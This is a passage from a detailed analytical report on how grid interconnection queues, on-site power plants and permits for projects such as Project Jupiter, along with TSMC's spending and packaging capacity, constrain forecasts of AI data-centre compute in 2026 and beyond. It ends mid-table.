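Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the law had started to slow speculative filings, but the evidence is thin. Growth fell from about 40 GW a month over the winter to a little over 20 GW a month between April and July, and ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) records a few cancellations that slightly reduced the total in early spring. But monthly changes depend heavily on when utilities submit their lists. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the jump past 410 GW to a batch of requests from one utility,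 Oncor.

The law was unlikely to shrink the queue, because anyone could still join it by submitting a form. Developers have to pay the fee, prove site control and post security only if they want a study, so these requirements limit which projects move forward but don't affect which are in the queue. They did limit progress, since 293 GW failed to qualify for Batch Zero. Those projects still count towards the headline figure, and their developers can presumably apply again in a later round.

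### How much of the requested load came online

In ERCOT's list from June 2025, developers had asked for a cumulative 18.2 GW by the end of 2025. lli-radar, a site that compiles ERCOT's slides, reports in *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* that 3.9 GW was running in March 2026, a rough realisation rate of 21%. Data Center Frontier's figure for April is 5.9 GW, which would make the rate 32%. A month's growth is unlikely to explain the gap, so the two figures probably count different things.

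Both rates are much lower than the 72% of data centres that Goldman Sachs counted as having opened on time in the past. This is partly because the bank counted only projects due within a year, while ERCOT's list includes every project whose developer has filled in the form. ERCOT also measures running load by the highest demand it has recorded at each site. A campus that asked for 500 MW and has filled a fifth of its halls counts as 100 MW, even if the developer finished the building and the connection on time.

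By March 2026, three months after the date in the request, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW of the requested 18.2 GW to draw power. The sites with permission were using less than half of what they had asked for.

The same list had 37.2 GW due by the end of 2026. In August, 17 data centres and cryptocurrency sites requesting a combined 6.6 GW needed only the final permission and expected to connect before the end of the year. Adding them to the 9.0 GW gives 15.6 GW, or 42% of the 37.2 GW. ERCOT may have approved more sites between March and August, but the total would still be far below the requests.

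### The governor's audit

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to check every data centre seeking a grid connection before letting it proceed. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) reports that he cited the 474 GW of requests in his letter and complained that some data centres had not answered a survey about their water and power use. Projects that broke the rules "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

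ERCOT stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more permission to draw power, which held up the 17 finished projects. These sites expect to reach a peak of 6.6 GW over five years, which is more than all the requested load that was running in the spring. The immediate loss was smaller, but a developer could have finished its building, installed its chips and still been unable to use the grid.

The audit may show how much of the queue is real. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that it would ask developers for documents to support promises they had previously only had to sign. Depending on how a project qualified, these can include purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, a binding contract with a builder and proof that a customer will use the power. Staff will also inspect some sites that are due to connect before April 2027. ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail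 or don't reply. It plans to publish the results on 10 December 2026.

The audit covers fewer small sites. In April ERCOT knew of 157 data centres and cryptocurrency sites between 25 and 75 MW, totalling 8.8 GW. These sites are subject to mandatory questions about their effect on the community, but not to the pause.

The research firm BloombergNEF estimates that the pause could delay about 50 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The delayed capacity would be half of what SemiAnalysis considered real and a tenth of the July queue. ERCOT has kept its deadline of 9 April 2027 for the Batch Zero results but may ask to move it.

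Texas also paused environmental permits for data centres, but that pause ended sooner. On 18 November, Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that state regulators had resumed their reviews.

For the next few months, ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments are a more useful guide than the queue. ERCOT checks whether the grid will stay stable as particular new sites connect, and a large site cannot draw power until it has been assessed. In August, ERCOT expected to assess six sites requesting about 2.0 GW for the first quarter of 2027, and up to 17 sites requesting 6.9 GW in the next assessment. Together these sites requested 8.8 GW, less than 2% of the queue. Sites with permission have tended to use half of the power they requested. If these sites do the same, they will eventually draw about 4.4 GW, but less in mid-2027.

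### What a minimum bill did in Ohio

The utility AEP Ohio serves the area around Columbus, including New Albany, where Meta is building Prometheus. It stopped accepting new data-centre connections in the area in March 2023 because its lines were nearly full, and enquiries built up to about 30 GW. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for new data centres above 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. They must also show that they can afford it and pay a fee if they leave early.

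When AEP Ohio reopened its queue under these terms, requests fell by 57%, to about 13 GW. Demand for data centres was not falling elsewhere. In Texas, where joining the queue took only a form, the queue grew by 45% between June and November of the same year.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the price. The 30 GW of enquiries had accumulated over more than two years, and some developers must have given up before the tariff existed. Others may have moved to another state or decided to generate their own power. Even so, much of the 30 GW disappeared once developers had to commit money, which is hard to explain if they had firm plans to use it.

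Unlike a fixed fee, a minimum bill also discourages developers from exaggerating how much power they need. Under the Ohio rule, a developer who reserves 1,000 MW and uses 400 MW pays for 850 MW. In Texas, the $100,000 fee is a minimum that doesn't have to rise with the size of the request, and the $50,000 per megawatt is small compared with twelve years of electricity bills. In March, Texas sites were using 43% of the power they had permission to draw, so a rule like Ohio's would have been expensive for many of them.

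More places may adopt such rules. Texas RE (2026), the body that monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, reports that in June 2026 federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their terms for data centres and other large users. One of the six is PJM, which covers Ohio. If the operators make speculative requests more expensive, queues could shrink even if developers build just as much capacity.

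### Discounting requests in a load forecast

Grid operators can't include the whole queue in their demand forecasts, because customers would then pay for power lines that nobody needs. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT assumed that new large loads would arrive 180 days late and that data centres would use 49.8% of the power they had requested, based on what existing ones had done. A 1,000 MW data centre due in January 2028 therefore entered the forecast as 498 MW from July. With these and other adjustments, ERCOT cut the utilities' forecast peak for 2031 from 218 GW to 145 GW, which removed more than half of the growth.

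The utilities' next forecast was much higher, at 368 GW in 2032 according to ABC13, which also reports that ERCOT considers the number wrong. ERCOT has postponed its own long-term forecast until it knows which Batch Zero projects are genuine base loads.

A simplified version of the adjustment shows why it is waiting:

forecast peak = record peak + (requests counted × share used)

| Requests counted | Amount | Forecast peak at 49.8% |
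|---|---|---|
| Base loads only | 65 GW | 118 GW |
| Base loads and undecided | 90 GW | 130 GW |
| Everything eligible for Batch Zero | 205 GW | 188 GW |
| All growth in the utilities' forecast | 282 GW | 226 GW |

The first row is slightly too high, because a few gigawatts of base load were already running and are part of the record peak. The last row assumes that all of the utilities' growth comes from data centres. Changing which requests are counted shifts the result by more than 100 GW, while raising the share used from 50% to 60% adds only 6.5 GW if the forecast is limited to base loads. The stage-weighted forecast for 2026 also depends more on which projects are counted than on the percentage chosen.

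Some critics think that official forecasts are too high even after such discounts. The consultancy London Economics argued in 2025 that US-wide forecasts implied that American data centres would take about 90% of the world's new AI chips through 2030. It wrote the report for an environmental law group that opposes new gas plants, but the argument doesn't depend on who paid for it. Because different utilities can count the same project, the national total can be impossibly high even if each utility discounts its own requests sensibly.

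The utilities argue for higher numbers. CenterPoint, which serves Houston, expects its load to grow by 50% by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection*). Utilities see contracts and deposits that outsiders don't, but they also earn a regulated return on the lines they build, which gives them an incentive to forecast growth.

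Electricity supply may limit growth before any of these forecasts comes true. Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) describes an ERCOT report from December 2025 in which the state's spare generating capacity shrinks every year to 2030 and becomes a serious concern from 2028, even with the discounted demand. Sierra Club cautions that the report compares scenarios and doesn't predict what will happen. Texas added about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media, but much of what developers are building there is solar panels and batteries, which cannot supply a data centre around the clock by themselves. Energy Central reports that about 35% of the gas projects proposed for a state loan fund had dropped out by late 2025, partly because their developers could not get turbines. Data-centre developers who build their own power plants to avoid the queue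 need the same turbines.

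## Power plants built for data centres, and the stalled New Mexico campus

A developer who builds a power plant beside a data centre can avoid waiting years for a grid connection, but must also do the work of a utility. OpenAI's partners have gone furthest with this. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of generating capacity that they are building for Stargate sites, more than the peak demand of any American city except New York. Two projects account for about three-quarters of it: 2.58 GW of gas engines in Shackelford County, Texas, and 2.45 GW of fuel cells for Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The Texas plant got its air permit in November 2026. That same month, the New Mexico developers asked to postpone their air permit hearing, and the buildings already standing on the site had no power.

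### Why developers build their own plants

Developers build power plants on site mainly to avoid the wait for a grid connection, which in northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven between 2022 and 2024. On-site generation also lets them choose land near gas rather than near spare grid capacity. Pacifico Energy plans its GW Ranch campus in the gas fields of West Texas, and The Energy Mag's *Texas Approves 7.65 GW Air Permit for Pacifico Energy's AI Power Campus* (2026) reports that it will need no new transmission lines.

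The disadvantage is that an isolated site has no other power plants to fall back on, so it needs spare generators. The engines at Shackelford add up to 2.58 GW, while Epoch AI estimates the campus's facility power at about 2 GW. A forecaster who used the engines' total capacity to estimate the campus's power would overestimate facility power by nearly 30% and IT power by more than 80%.

Spare machines also add to the cost. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's cost at Abilene, including gas plants, is $19.2 billion per gigawatt, more than twice what one of Amazon's partners plans to spend per gigawatt on a grid-connected project in Texas. On-site generation has not always been faster, either. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which runs on grid power, passed 1 GW before any Stargate site did. But Amazon started clearing that land in early 2024, and a developer requesting a similar connection today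 might wait much longer.

### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and reactors

Most large gas plants on the American grid are combined-cycle plants. They burn gas in one turbine and use its exhaust heat to make steam for another, which makes them efficient. The wait for gas turbines is usually about five years, but up to seven for this type, according to Cleanview. A developer with a turbine already on order still needs several years to start producing power. When Texas agreed to lend money for a 1,350 MW gas plant in October 2025, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan* (2025) gave 2029 as the date for first power.

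Data-centre developers have therefore turned to smaller machines. In December 2024, Crusoe ordered ten aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, from GE Vernova for Abilene. It ordered 19 more for the site in June 2025. Other developers also ordered these turbines, and the wait for them grew too. For Shackelford, Vantage instead ordered more than 670 reciprocating (piston) engines of about 3.9 MW each.

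Fuel cells convert gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They produce very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, but they still need a steady supply of gas and emit carbon dioxide. Before the AI boom, customers of the leading American maker, Bloom Energy, usually installed a few megawatts at a time. Jupiter would need up to 2,275 clusters of about 1.1 MW each.

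Small machines can be delivered sooner, and a developer can start the first ones while installing the rest, so a campus can open in stages. But nobody has much experience of running hundreds of them together without a grid, or of handling the sudden swings in demand that AI computing causes.

Nuclear deals take much longer to deliver power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years. The owner, Constellation, first planned to restart it in 2028 and later brought the date forward to 2027. Restarts are relatively quick because the reactor already exists, although federal nuclear regulators must approve the work. Very few closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart, and new designs will take longer. Under Google's 2024 agreement with Kairos Power, the first small reactor is planned for 2030 and 500 MW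 by 2035.

Some nuclear announcements add no generation. In 2025, for example, Amazon contracted with Talen Energy for 1.92 GW from a Pennsylvania plant that was already running. Such a contract may help Amazon secure electricity, but it leaves less for other customers. For forecasts of AI compute before 2030, gas matters far more than nuclear power.

### Minor and major air permits

Every gas-fired plant needs an air permit, and how long approval takes depends heavily on the state and the plant's emissions. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a site that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally counts as a major source. Its developer must model the effect on the surrounding air and use the best available pollution controls. A developer can avoid this longer review by accepting a binding limit below 250 tons, for example by agreeing to run the plant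 for fewer hours.

Texas handles minor permits quickly. Crusoe received one for a 360 MW plant at Abilene six days after applying. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* describes how such permits can leave neighbours unaware of a power plant until its exhaust stacks go up. In New Jersey, the developer of Nebius's campus secured 400 MW of engines from a Norwegian maker of cruise-ship engines but has repeatedly failed to get a minor permit. Cleanview expects a major permit to take years, if the state grants it at all.

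Even very large plants have won approval quickly in Texas. The developer Fermi America received preliminary approval for 6 GW of gas generation in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fermi Secures Initial Approval for Gas Plant to Power AI* (2025). Less than four months later, state regulators approved 93 turbines with more than 5 GW of capacity, according to Plautz's *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* (2026).

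### Turbine makers and the last gas boom

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova reported about 83 GW of turbines on order or reserved at the end of 2025, roughly half of it reservations. The company planned to reach 20 GW of output a year in the second half of 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. At 20 GW a year, building all the turbines on order or reserved would take about four years, which fits the waits buyers report.

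Cleanview writes that the three manufacturers did not plan to expand much and preferred to raise prices. GE Vernova's increase from 20 to 24 GW fits that description fairly well, but Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it aimed to double its capacity within two years. Siemens Energy announced in February 2026 that it would invest $1 billion in American factories, including turbine production in North Carolina.

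It is hard to tell what share of turbine orders is for data centres. A utility may order a turbine to supply a data centre, serve other customers or replace an old coal plant, and often has more than one of these reasons. Adding turbine orders to data-centre announcements would also count some projects twice.

The manufacturers are cautious because an earlier boom in gas plants left them with excess factory capacity. From the late 1990s, independent power companies in the United States ordered turbines because they expected electricity demand and prices to keep rising. Developers added roughly 200 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2005, including almost 60 GW in 2002 alone. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, when many of those plants were already under construction. Lenders withdrew, many regions ended up with more generation than they needed, and developers cancelled orders.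 Calpine, one of the largest builders, filed for bankruptcy in December 2005, and by 2006 developers were adding only around 10 GW a year.

Part of this could happen again, because customers can drop reservations if they lose confidence in AI, and a new factory may open just as demand falls. But the earlier buyers were mostly speculating on the price of electricity, whereas a data-centre developer usually wants the power for its own site. Utilities also need new plants for reasons unrelated to AI, so they could take over some of the turbines that data centres no longer want.

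The earlier boom also suggests that turbine orders predict how many power plants will be built better than they predict how much those plants will run. Developers built about 200 GW of plants, many of which ran far less than planned. A full order book today is good evidence that manufacturers will deliver turbines but weaker evidence of AI compute, because a turbine can stand idle, serve other customers or wait for a permit.

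### Signals of commitment

The table ranks the signals that an on-site power plant will run, from weakest to strongest.

| Signal | What the developer has done | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Published a plan | Almost anything |
| Reserved factory slot | Paid a deposit for a place in the production schedule | The developer gives up the slot |
| Firm order | Signed a contract for the machines | The machines go to another site |
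| Air permit | Obtained permission to run them | No money, machines or tenant |
| Gas supply | Secured a working pipeline connection | Late installation or faults |
| First power | Started generating | Outages, or no chips to supply |

Developers don't always go through these steps in sequence. In Texas, where permits can be quick, a permit may show less commitment than an order for machines. Regulators have approved 7.65 GW for Pacifico's GW Ranch, but the first phase is only 1 GW. Pacifico hopes to start that phase in the first half of 2027 and expects to pass 5 GW in the early 2030s. OK Energy Today's *Final permitting granted for Fermi's big energy project at Amarillo* (2026) reported that six turbines were waiting at the Port of Houston when the state approved 93 for Fermi's campus.

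Most proposed gas plants in Texas are still at an early stage. Texas Standard's *Developer calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the 'largest power project'* cites data showing 11 gas plant projects under construction in the state and 102 that had not started construction. These include plants for the grid as well as for data centres.

Outside Texas, getting a permit may be the hardest step in building a power plant for a data centre. Project Jupiter's backers have ordered machines and put up buildings, but by November 2026 they had neither an air permit for the power plant nor a pipeline to supply it.

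### Project Jupiter's two gas plants

The Jupiter campus covers 1,400 acres near the Mexican border. Its developers, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings. Oracle is the tenant and will host computing for OpenAI. A state law lets the campus generate its own electricity with a microgrid, a small power system that can run independently of the main grid. In *How a law to allow microgrids made way for a massive data* (Guzmán, 2026), critics complain that a last-minute amendment let the project avoid public regulation.

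Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the project's history from state and federal filings. The developers first proposed two separate gas plants, East and West, and the state's Environment Department received both applications on 17 November 2025. The developers requested annual nitrogen oxide limits of 248.90 tons for one plant and 249.97 tons for the other, both just below the 250-ton threshold. Counted as a single source, the plants would have had a limit of almost 499 tons, about twice the threshold.

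In December the department found that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that limits so close to the threshold would be unenforceable. The application for West also left the choice of equipment open, listing 34 turbines of two different makes, "depending on availability for purchase".

On 23 March 2026 the department moved its target for a decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. It had received about 7,155 comments, and the developers had said they would soon change their plans. They had publicly scheduled construction to start in late 2025 and operations in late 2026.

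The developers withdrew both applications on 27 April and applied to use Bloom's fuel cells instead. The new plant would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which is below the 250-ton threshold and 93% less than the combined limit for the two gas plants. But the developers needed a new permit, and the campus still depended on gas. The fuel-cell plant would also emit an estimated 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as Albuquerque, according to D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*.

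### The blocked pipeline

The gas is supposed to arrive through the Green Chile pipeline, which is 17.77 miles long and 24 inches wide (Federal Register, 2026). Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, signed a contract in September 2025 with 15 August 2026 as the date for the first gas. The pipeline would cost about $60 million, or 0.04% of the investment that the developers have discussed for the campus.

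In January 2026 Transwestern applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates pipelines that carry gas across state lines. It used a fast procedure that lets a company build a small project without a full review unless someone raises an objection the company cannot resolve. FERC's staff objected on 13 April because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Transwestern failed to resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed, so on 15 May FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land.

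That request mattered because New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, had refused in March to let the pipeline cross state trust land. Transwestern told FERC under oath that it had no workable alternative. Garcia Richard refused again on 15 July, citing low revenue for the state and environmental harm (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). A month later, Transwestern postponed the pipeline's start to 1 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*).

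The commissioner's decision may not be final. In *PennEast v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a pipeline company with federal approval can take the land it needs even if a state owns it. If FERC approves the route, Transwestern could therefore go to court for access, though that would take time.

In October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged FERC's environmental review of the pipeline because it left out the effects of the data centre. He argued that "this pipeline has no reason to exist other than to provide fuel" for Jupiter (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). If FERC or a court agrees, the commission may have to prepare a much longer environmental impact statement before approving the pipeline. Transwestern considers February 2027 the earliest possible date, and a later one is likely.

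Oracle has considered trucking in gas in the meantime, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), a blog post that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the cost of trucked gas at about four times that of pipeline gas. Oracle has run a site near Salt Lake City on trucked gas for more than a year.

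Trucks might deliver enough gas to start the first computers, but they could supply only a small part of the campus. The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day for about 2,460 MW of fuel cells, or roughly 16 million cubic feet for every 100 MW. If a large trailer holds half a million cubic feet, 100 MW would take about 32 deliveries a day and the whole campus about 800. Even with trucked gas, the fuel cells would still need their air permit.

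### The air permit and Oracle's notice

In July the state scheduled the permit hearing for 19 October, then two weeks later moved it up to 14 September (Bowling, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*). The state Supreme Court halted the permit process in August because of challenges by environmental groups. It unanimously rejected the challenges and let the process resume on 17 September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

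A week later Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the unit of the investment firm Blue Owl that is developing the campus. A force majeure clause excuses a company from a contractual obligation when events outside its control prevent it from performing. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reports that Oracle cited delays in securing power. According to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, Oracle wanted protection from rent payments if delays affected a launch planned for 2028, and said it was not leaving the project.

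In October, emails from the Environment Department showed that new modelling had doubled the estimated concentrations of some pollutants, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Oracle proposed a revised design that would cut permitted emissions by about 35%, including more than 3 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to a WebWire press release, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*. The revision may help the application succeed, but it gave regulators a new design to check within weeks of their 23 November deadline.

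Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) had already suggested that the decision could be delayed. By the end of October, Searchlight New Mexico thought the timetable looked unrealistic (*Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*, 2026). On 5 November, Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (2026) reported that the state and the developers had jointly asked to postpone the hearing. The developers had pressed for speed for months, and this was the first time they had sought more time for the permit.

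Oracle has told county commissioners that it would have to buy power from a grid provider if the permit fails. The campus would then face the wait for grid power that on-site generation was supposed to avoid.

### 2027, 2028 or 2029

Five dates for the campus have circulated, and they refer to different stages.

| Date | Source | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Developers' original schedule | Start of operations |
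| First half of 2027 | Oracle, June 2026 | Delivery to the customer |
| 2028 | Reports on Oracle's notice, September 2026 | Planned launch |
| 2029 | SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | First power |
| November 2029 | Fuel-cell permit application | Power plant complete |

Oracle's date of early 2027 is no longer realistic. Gentin (2026) reports in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* that work on the power plant had not begun by mid-October. Even if the developers got the permit in January and the pipeline opened in February, they would have only a few months to install the first fuel cells and start the computers. Oracle gave the date on 10 June, after FERC had moved the pipeline to a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues, using public filings, rightly rejected the date that month.

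The campus may get its first power before the project's own date of 2029. Bloom's units can start in stages, so a plant due to be complete in November 2029 could supply one building much earlier, perhaps with trucked gas at first. If the air permit and the pipeline both go through in the first half of 2027, some computing could plausibly start in 2028. If FERC has to repeat its environmental work or the pipeline company has to sue for land, 2029 becomes more likely. In either case, a forecaster should not count the full 2.45 GW before the end of 2029.

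That would delay the first power by one to three years from the original schedule. The worldwide loss of AI compute could be smaller, since Oracle can install chips at other sites if it has powered buildings for them.

The buildings have been a misleading signal of when the campus will open. In October crews were working near the cooling equipment, which analysts look for in satellite images. Epoch AI's usual estimate of 150 days from roof to operation would give a date long before the power plant could be ready. At a campus with on-site generation, progress on the power plant and its gas supply is a better guide than progress on the data halls.

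### Shackelford County

Shackelford is a useful comparison because its power plant is about the same size and its customers are again Oracle and OpenAI. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that Texas regulators issued the permit for 2,582 MW of gas engines in November 2026, when construction was already well advanced. Texas had briefly paused environmental permits for data centres earlier in the autumn.

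OpenAI had tried to stay on good terms with the state, promising in an August letter to Governor Abbott to support new power generation in Texas (OpenAI, 2026). It is unclear whether this promise affected the permit.

Vantage and its partners took a risk similar to the one in New Mexico by ordering engines and building before they had permission to run the plant. They succeeded in Texas, and the two projects differed mainly in the approvals they needed. A forecast based only on spending or the number of buildings would not have distinguished them.

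The permit doesn't set a date for first power, and Vantage still has to install and test more than 670 engines. The site was receiving gas by truck in October, which suggests its permanent supply was not yet complete. Vantage had promised the first building for late 2026, but because the permit arrived only in November, the first large group of chips is more likely to start in 2027. The campus could then grow to about 2 GW of facility power as engines come into service, if the spare engines remain in reserve.

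## TSMC's spending plans and packaging capacity as a forecast of AI chip supply

Data centres need chips as well as power, and most AI chips pass through TSMC's factories. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that the industry will ship 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them. TSMC also makes many of the processors inside them. Nvidia's GPUs and Broadcom's and Marvell's custom chips depend heavily on its factories, according to a report cited by the research firm TrendForce. When one chip designer wins customers from another, total supply hardly changes, because both use the same production lines. TSMC's plans are therefore a better guide to global AI chip supply than any single designer's.

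TSMC updates its spending and revenue forecasts during the year, and it raised both in 2026. Outside estimates of its packaging capacity at the end of 2026 also rose, from 88,000 wafers a month in a June 2025 estimate to about 130,000 in later ones.

### The delay between spending and output

TSMC's capital expenditure was $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, according to the transcript of its January results call (TSMC, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The company changed its 2026 spending guidance on the next two calls (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026; TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In October it raised only its revenue forecast (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

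| Date of guidance | 2026 capital expenditure | 2026 revenue growth, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% |
| April 2026 | High end of $52–56 billion | Above 30% |
| July 2026 | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% |
| October 2026 | $60–64 billion | About 44% |

The spending in each row of the table has little effect on the growth in that row. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in January that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the 2026 budget would add "almost none" to output that year and "a little bit" in 2027. TSMC was spending to increase output in 2028 and 2029.

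Spending from two or three years earlier doesn't explain the growth either. TSMC spent about $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024 (the 2023 figure follows from its three-year total of $101 billion), yet its revenue grew by 35.9% in 2025 and should grow by about 44% in 2026.

TSMC got much of the extra output from existing factories by raising productivity and converting equipment from 5-nanometre (nm) chips to the newer 3 nm generation. Its 3 nm capacity grew from about 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, according to the report TrendForce cites. The first of its new 3 nm factories will not start volume production until 2027.

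Higher prices account for some of the revenue growth. On the January call, Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete, estimated that TSMC's average price per wafer had risen by around 20% in 2025, partly because customers bought more of the newest and most expensive wafers. If the same happened in 2026, 44% more revenue would mean only about 20% more wafers:

1.44 ÷ 1.20 = 1.20

Capital expenditure can also overstate future output, because each new generation of factory costs more. Finance chief Wendell Huang said that 2 nm capacity costs substantially more than 3 nm capacity for the same number of wafers. The midpoint of the 2026 range is about twice what TSMC spent in 2024, but it will add less than twice as much wafer capacity.

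TSMC could also fall short of its spending plan. Its capital expenditure was $40.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 ($11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion). To reach even the bottom of its range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, almost a quarter more than in the second, its highest so far this year. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October call, reports that the company described equipment supply as tight. If TSMC misses its range, late equipment would be a more likely reason than weak demand.

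For 2027, 张 cites analysts' forecasts of TSMC's spending that average $75 billion and go as high as $90 billion, though TSMC said it was too early to give a figure. With the usual delay, most of that money would affect chip supply from 2029.

TSMC can add packaging capacity more quickly. It puts 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, into advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). If TSMC has a building ready, it could order machines in January and use them before the end of the year. Total capital expenditure is too broad to show these additions, so analysts try to count packaging capacity directly.

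### Estimates of packaging capacity for the end of 2026

Packaging capacity is usually measured as the number of wafers a month that TSMC can process with CoWoS, its advanced packaging method. TSMC doesn't normally publish this number, so the monthly figures come from analysts, investors and equipment suppliers. In October 2025, management declined to give an analyst its 2026 capacity plan, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. In May 2026, the company did forecast capacity growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

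One of the earliest figures for packaging capacity in 2026 comes from a report by the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ, which TechPowerUp had reposted by October 2024. Suppliers had at first expected 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, and demand was already pushing that estimate up. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast only 88,000. It expected Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs to slow and American export restrictions to cut sales to China sharply, and it thought a packaging shortage in 2026 was relatively unlikely.

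By the end of 2025 expectations had recovered. Yahoo Finance's *Prediction* (2025) described an increase of around 66% from 75,000, which gives about 125,000. In March Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, described the same number as TSMC's own target. In June TrendForce (2026) reported investors' estimates of 120,000 to 140,000, and TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reported that the bank Mizuho had raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000.

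Equipment makers quoted in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) said in July that TSMC had originally planned CoWoS capacity of 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 but would pass 130,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000 in September. Nobody has published a measured year-end figure, so the table uses 130,000 as a provisional result.

| Date of estimate | Source | Wafers a month, end of 2026 | Difference from 130,000 |
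|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2024 | Suppliers, via MoneyDJ | 100,000–120,000 | 8% to 23% lower |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 | 32% lower |
| December 2025 | Yahoo Finance | About 125,000 | 4% lower |
| March 2026 | IDC | 125,000 | 4% lower |
| June 2026 | Investors, via TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 | 8% lower to 8% higher |
| July 2026 | Mizuho | 140,000 | 8% higher |

The early estimates for 2026 were too low, but MoneyDJ's forecast for 2025 was too high. It gave 80,000 wafers a month, 7% to 14% above later estimates of 70,000 to 75,000. Raising every CoWoS estimate by a third to correct for the June 2025 error would have made the 2025 forecast and most 2026 estimates less accurate. DIGITIMES misjudged demand but judged existing capacity well. Its forecast of 88,000 was a 26% increase, which implies about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

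Estimates for 2027 differ widely. Chen gives at least 200,000 wafers a month, and the equipment makers said some in the market hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. AsiaAI.FYI gives 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028. The 260,000 figure therefore appears with two dates, and a forecaster who used the earlier one could overestimate packaging capacity at the end of 2027 by 30%.

### Why TSMC's own guidance runs low

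TSMC's revenue guidance has been too low more consistently than the packaging estimates have. The guidance range for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from a transcript posted by the broker Futu, and the other ranges come from TSMC's own calls.

| Quarter | Guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|
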